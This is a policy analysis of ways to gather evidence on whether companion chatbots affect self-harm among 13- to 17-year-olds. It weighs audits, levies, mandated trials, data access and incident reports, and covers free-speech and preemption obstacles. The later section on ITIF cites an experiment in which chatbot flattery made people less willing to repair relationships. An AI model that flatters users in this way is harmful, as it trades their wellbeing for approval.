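| Safe AI for Kids Act | The state | The product, tested with simulated children |

None of these clearly requires an auditor to find out how users fare. The model bill comes closest, because its yearly counts of teenage users and crisis activations come from real use, but the company compiles them and the evaluator doesn't have to check them. The bill would make companies delete conversations after a year in most cases. This protects teenagers' privacy, but a researcher who wanted to know how a 14-year-old's chats related to her health at 16 would have to obtain the chats before they were deleted.

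Evaluators inside a company are best placed to study real use because they have access to the usage data. For example, METR or Transluce could check the classifiers behind OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in distress. The forum's letter asks that embedded evaluators examine significant incidents of real-world harm. The evaluators would still need clinicians and a way to contact users, and an AI laboratory normally has neither. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that auditors receive logs, complaints and incident records, and that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid result, so that a company could not pass an audit by withholding records that would have shown a problem.

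### Evidence on who should choose

Research on financial auditing gives mixed support to the worry about company-chosen auditors. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, Lennox (2000) estimated that British companies would have received bad opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about changing auditors, which suggests that companies stay or switch partly to get a better opinion. But in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned higher fees from a financially distressed American company were no less likely to warn that it might fail. They suggest that auditors fear lawsuits and a ruined reputation more than they want to please a client.

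AI auditors have less to fear than accountants do. Few have a long reputation to lose, and nobody knows what a court would consider a negligent chatbot audit. One draft bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This might attract more evaluators, but it would weaken the threat of lawsuits, which, along with concern for reputation, seems to keep accountants honest.

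The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state regulator on 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other staff remeasured some of the same chimneys to check the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

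Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to audit than a chatbot. A meter can check a chimney's emissions against a legal limit, but two honest auditors could disagree about how to judge a reply about suicide, as OpenAI's clinicians often did. A regulator could still catch large errors. If an auditor reported bad replies in 2% of conversations and the true figure was 10%, a second team that repeated 100 of the tests would find about 10 bad replies on average,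 instead of 2.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill shares the Gujarat reform's common fund and assigned evaluators, but lacks its repeat measurements and bonus for accuracy. It also lets officials pick evaluators from the list instead of drawing lots, so a company could lobby for the one it prefers. The plan by Kalkar and colleagues includes more of the missing parts. An oversight body would inspect randomly chosen audits, and part of the common fund would pay for other evaluators to repeat the work. Evaluators would be paid for completing each stage, whatever they found. The plan needs several institutions that don't exist yet, whereas a state that adopted the model bill could add a lottery and a second round of testing with a few extra lines.

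## Comparing the options on one question

The ways of getting evidence are easiest to compare on a single question: does regular use of a companion chatbot raise or lower self-harm among 13- to 17-year-olds? Either is plausible, since a chatbot may draw a lonely teenager further away from friends or help them through a night when nobody else is awake.

Self-harm here means deliberately injuring or poisoning oneself, with or without wanting to die. A regular user is a teenager who talks to a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant at least once a week. This definition is based on use because people disagree about which products are companions. JCOTS, the Virginia commission, sees no useful policy distinction between an app sold as a companion and ChatGPT used as one. ITIF, a technology think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026)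 that laws should distinguish the two, so that rules about emotional attachment don't burden customer service bots. A study can avoid the dispute by recording which app each teenager uses and how.

The dates, costs and sample sizes below are rough estimates based on the prices and delays already described, not published forecasts. They assume that a fifth of teenagers are regular users, that 10% of other teenagers harm themselves in a given year, that regular use raises this to 12%, and that following one participant for a year costs $500.

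### What each option would deliver

One of OpenAI's $1 million grants would pay for a survey of 2,000 teenagers. If half were regular users, the researchers would have about a 92% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, but only a 30% chance of detecting the assumed rise to 12%. They would have results around the end of 2028, allowing six months for ethical approval and recruitment, a year of follow-up and six months of analysis. The researchers would have to rely on the teenagers' memories of how much they had chatted.

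A levy could pay for ten times as many participants. With 20,000 teenagers, 4,000 of them regular users, the chance of detecting the rise to 12% would be about 94%, and the industry would share the $10 million cost. But a legislature must first create the levy. Britain took 20 years to use the levy power in its Gambling Act, and even with a quick legislature, results would probably come four years after the law passed. A large sample also doesn't remove confounding, because depressed teenagers may turn to chatbots more often.

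A regulator with the power to order studies could make the main companies run a trial. Researchers could recruit existing users, with their parents' consent, and give a random half a version that has no memory or that closes at night, since it would be unethical to assign companion chatbots to 14-year-olds to see whether they hurt themselves. About 7,700 participants would be enough to detect a fall from 12% to 10%, and the trial would cost the companies about $3.8 million. If recruitment took the 24 months that the FDA recommends for devices, results would arrive about three and a half years after the order. They would show whether the feature caused self-harm, but not how the users would have fared without any chatbot.

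Congress could also have the government do the research. According to JCOTS's summary, the SAFE BOTs Act would direct the health department to run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. ITIF reports that the bill became part of the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that the House passed in June 2026. Taxpayers would fund the study, which would end in 2031 if it began in 2027.

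From January 2027, researchers can apply for ChatGPT's records under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, but most companion apps have too few EU users to be covered. The best design would be a case-control study comparing teenagers treated in hospital for self-harm with other teenagers. To detect a 20% higher risk among regular users, researchers would need about 2,800 patients and the same number of other teenagers, all willing to link their chats to their medical records. The study would cost $2.8 million, which the researchers would have to raise themselves. Results might arrive in 2029 and would cover only ChatGPT, perhaps only conversations in which it searched the web.

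Incident reports would come much sooner, within weeks of a reporting law taking effect, and a public office could probably handle them for a few million dollars a year. But in a country with a million regular users, about 100,000 would harm themselves each year even if chatbots had no effect, and a few hundred reports couldn't show whether the true number was higher. They also wouldn't show any benefit, since hardly anyone would report that a conversation had stopped her from cutting herself.

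An outside auditor could test the main apps in three to six months, using simulated teenagers. This would cost perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars per company, and the company would usually pay. The auditor could report how often each app missed a mention of self-harm or failed to alert a parent, but not what happened to any real teenager.

| Option | Independence | Data access | Speed | Ability to show cause | Privacy risk | Cost and who pays |
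|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company grant | Fairly low: the company picks the studies | Low | 2 years | Low | Low | $1 million, company |
| Levy-funded study | High | Low without a legal right | 4 years after the law | Medium | Medium | $10 million, industry |
| Required study | Medium: the company runs it | High | 3½ years after the order | High for a feature | High | $3.8 million, companies |
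| Researcher access | High | High, but only for the largest services | 2 years | Medium with health records | High | $2.8 million, researchers' funders |
| Incident reporting | Medium | Very low | Weeks | Very low | Medium | A few million a year, taxpayers |
| Outside audit | Depends on who chooses the auditor | Product, sometimes records | 3 to 6 months | None for self-harm | Low to medium | A few hundred thousand per company, usually the company |

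### What the options trade away

Independent researchers tend to get less access to data. A developer has little reason to open its records to scientists it didn't choose, and OpenAI's trial with MIT, which drew on usage records, had OpenAI staff among its authors. With a legal right to data, researchers wouldn't have to rely on the company's goodwill, but the European version of that right doesn't cover most of the apps in question.

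The quick options also answer a different question from the slow ones. An audit could show by mid-2027 that an app ignores messages about cutting, and the developer could fix this without waiting to learn whether companion chatbots increase self-harm overall. That answer would arrive around 2030 and describe products from two or three years earlier.

Legal orders can make companies less candid. A company under an order will answer the question it was asked, probably after legal review, and has no reason to mention anything else it has noticed. OpenAI had no legal duty to publish its estimate of users with suicidal intent. If every such estimate led to an expensive order, other companies might decide not to make one. But companies can also become less open without an order, as Meta's restrictions on its own researchers showed. A regulator could reduce the problem by ordering studies from every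 large company at once.

### Options that need each other

The levy-funded study would be much better with usage data. If teenagers misremembered their chatbot use, the researchers might put a fifth of regular users and a fifth of the others in the wrong group. The measured gap would then shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.2. With equal groups, the study would need about 21,300 participants instead of 7,700, and would cost $10.7 million instead of $3.8 million. Accurate records would therefore save the study almost $7 million. However, a right to data is of little use to a psychiatrist who can't afford to recruit patients.

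Incident reports need a denominator, and Virginia could get a crude one cheaply. JCOTS recommends that companies report adverse incidents to the state's mental health department, and that the department collect data from local clinics on crises linked to digital products. If the clinics asked every teenage patient about chatbot use, the department could compare the answers with surveys of teenagers in general. JCOTS cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. If 64% of teenage patients in crisis also used them, the comparison would show no sign of a problem, though a survey about using chatbots for companionship would be a better guide.

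Audits can support both. A scientist who receives a company's count of teenage users can't tell whether the company's age estimates are accurate, but an auditor inside the company can check them.

### The burden on small firms

A $3.8 million study would be a small expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article about medical AI by a health lawyer and an investment adviser, cites estimates that a digital health start-up should plan for $75,000 to $250,000 in basic regulatory and security costs, and more than $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance. *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that monitoring products after release favours large companies, which already have the staff and software for it. Specialist firms may eventually sell compliance services to small developers, but the article leaves open whether they will appear soon enough.

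Exempting every small company would be risky, because a little-known companion app may have weaker safeguards than ChatGPT. Size doesn't guarantee safety either. CPI cites a study in which publicly traded companies made just over half of the AI medical devices on the American market but accounted for more than 90% of recall events. This doesn't show that small companies make safer devices, because the publicly traded companies' devices may have had more users.

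Sharing the cost would help more than an exemption. If companies split the cost of the $3.8 million trial in proportion to their number of teenage users, a company with 1% of those users would pay $38,000. Under a levy of 0.05% of revenue, a start-up with sales of $2 million would pay $1,000. JCOTS suggests letting companies earn an exemption by limiting their products, for instance by capping conversations at three hours or not keeping memories between them. Most of the state laws modelled on California's instead exempt categories such as customer service bots and video game characters.

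The rules for medical AI are still unsettled. In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in use, and CPI reports that the replies were divided.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer then has no record of the conversations, can't count the users and can't withdraw a version that turns out to be harmful. The number of downloads is a poor estimate of the number of users, since one download may serve one person or an app with a million customers.

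The app is the easier case, because a company that builds a companion app on an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers can keep the same records as OpenAI. JCOTS recommends that chatbot laws cover both developers and the companies that deploy their models, which would put the duty on whoever has the data. Researchers studying teenagers who run a model at home would have to rely on surveys, donated chats and reports from families, and none of the European or American rules on data access changes that.

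Open-weight models are easier to test than models available only through a company's service. A downloaded model doesn't change without notice, so a researcher can reproduce a dangerous reply months later, and no company can close the researcher's account. But the results apply only to that version, and users can alter the model or remove its safeguards.

Strict rules for companies could also push some teenagers towards models without central records and make the remaining data misleading. Suppose an app has 100,000 regular users, and 10,000 of them harm themselves in a year. The company tightens its safeguards, and 5,000 users leave for models they run themselves. If 2,000 of those would have harmed themselves, the rate among the remaining users falls from 10% to 8.4% even though no one is better off.

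### Free-speech challenges in the United States

American companies can challenge a duty to publish information as compelled speech under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests that courts use. Under the most lenient, called *Zauderer* after a 1985 case, a state can require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", serve a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome. Under the middle test, *Central Hudson*, a law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

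Courts used to apply the lenient test to most factual disclosures by businesses, but they have become less predictable since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the table's rulings on phones, social media, children and training data. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports the Colorado ruling, and Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports the one on emissions.

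| What companies had to disclose | Result |
|---|---|
| That carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed radiation guidelines | Upheld in 2019 |
| How social media companies handle hate speech and misinformation | Blocked in 2024 |
| Risks that online services pose to children, and steps to reduce them | Blocked |
| Health effects of social media, to minors in Colorado | Blocked in November 2025 |
| Summaries of the data used to train AI models | Allowed in March 2026 while the case continues |
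| Greenhouse gas emissions | Allowed in November 2026 for companies' own operations and purchased energy, paused for indirect emissions |

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more suspicious of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works. If they are right, a law that asks a company to assess its chatbot's effect on self-harm faces much greater legal risk than one that requires it to report the number of teenage users, their hours of use and the model version. The risk for a required count of users with signs of suicidal intent falls in between. The blocked social media law also required statistics on content that companies had flagged, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, but its categories were politically contested, whereas suicidal intent is a clinical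 matter.

Keeping the information confidential may not solve the problem, because the reports on risks to children were blocked even though they would have gone to California's attorney general and not to the public. It may be safer to ask companies for existing records and let scientists draw the conclusions. A regulator can then publish those conclusions in its own name. Trade secrets raise a separate objection, which LawAI thinks SB 53 partly avoids by letting companies redact them.

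The main case now is a challenge by xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, to California's law on training data. The judge who let the law stand in March used the middle test and said xAI might still win. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief urging the appeals court to use a relaxed standard for accurate information about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports experts' fears that a broad ruling could threaten disclosure laws across the country. The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November 2026, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

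Companies also object to warnings that the state writes for them. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York on 13 November over its warning messages for websites (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). However, another recent ruling may help researchers. An appeals court found that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to defeat California's requirement that platforms estimate children's ages (Bloomberg Government, *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*, 2026). Without such estimates, a company can't say how many of its users are teenagers.

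### Federal efforts to override state law

Most American rules on chatbots come from the states. According to JCOTS, 16 states passed chatbot laws between January and July 2026. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI heavily. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the effort from an executive order in December 2025, which set up a task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has that power.

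By late November, no court had settled the matter and Congress had not passed an override. But the threat of a lawsuit can weaken a law without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements.

The main bill in Congress has changed to leave more power with the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The resulting FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are three of the main ways to get safety evidence. It would keep state protections for minors in place. On 19 November, Trahan proposed that more protective state laws should also remain in force,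 and a Democratic House will take up the question in January 2027.

A state law on teenagers' self-harm therefore has a better chance of surviving than one on adults' delusions. The executive order also exempts child safety, and JCOTS notes that several states have focused on minors for that reason. If this continues, American regulators may learn much more about teenagers than about adults, although JCOTS found documented harm in both groups. The SAFE BOTs Act is an exception, because it would order the four-year study of minors but also block state laws on the matters it covers.

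### Acting before the evidence is in

ITIF favors funding research, giving parents better controls and encouraging companies to agree on shared standards over banning chatbots or limiting hours of use. It points out that chatbots are available at night and in places with few therapists, and that bans require companies to check adults' ages as well. A vague duty to prevent harm could make companies block useful conversations about suicide or eating disorders. ITIF supports some mandates, including a signal from a child's device to apps that the user is underage, and sees value in laws that require crisis referrals.

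ITIF's argument is weakest on flattery. It cites the *Science* experiment on sycophancy as proof that users prefer affirming chatbots, but the experiment also found that flattery made people less willing to repair a relationship. Teenagers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot is good for them. ITIF also asks Congress to pay for studies but doesn't ask companies to share usage data, so the studies would have the same weaknesses as the survey described above.

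Others want to restrict the products first. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors, and Bernstein's recall proposal would let such products return after a redesign. The best argument for this approach is that children may die before a study that ends in 2030 can help them. A company also has a stronger reason to finish the research if it can't sell the product without evidence than if it is already selling it.

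But a ban could do harm if companion chatbots help teenagers. Suppose a million teenagers in a country use them regularly, and the chatbots either raise their yearly rate of self-harm from 10% to 12% or lower it to 9%. A fully effective ban would prevent 20,000 teenagers a year from harming themselves if the chatbots were harmful, and lead another 10,000 to harm themselves if they were helpful. On those figures, a ban would be right if the probability that chatbots are harmful was above one in three. Nobody can calculate that probability yet, and teenagers would evade a real ban.

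Restrictions face free-speech challenges too. *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors* (Bissell, 2026) describes a February ruling that blocked limits on children's use of social media. In June, another court upheld Ohio's restrictions, a decision Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt attributes to a "moral panic". Neither ruling concerned chatbots, and JCOTS notes that lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* notes that the Supreme Court considers commercial disclosure rules less restrictive of speech than bans, so a state may find it easier to require data than to remove a product.

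JCOTS takes a position between the two. It argues that, with social media, voluntary promises mostly failed and missing data delayed action. It recommends safeguards now, reporting requirements to build the evidence, and a review of the reported data after one year. Its argument is more persuasive for cheap, reversible measures such as crisis referrals and break reminders than for a ban, because a mistake would do less harm.

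State laws could produce evidence because they start at different times. Researchers could compare self-harm in states that have restricted companion chatbots with self-harm in states that haven't yet, before and after each law. The effect would be hard to detect, because if a law halved regular use, the yearly self-harm rate among all teenagers would fall only from 10.4% to 10.2% under the assumptions above. Researchers would need hospital records from many states. A federal law that imposed the same rules everywhere at once would remove the comparison.
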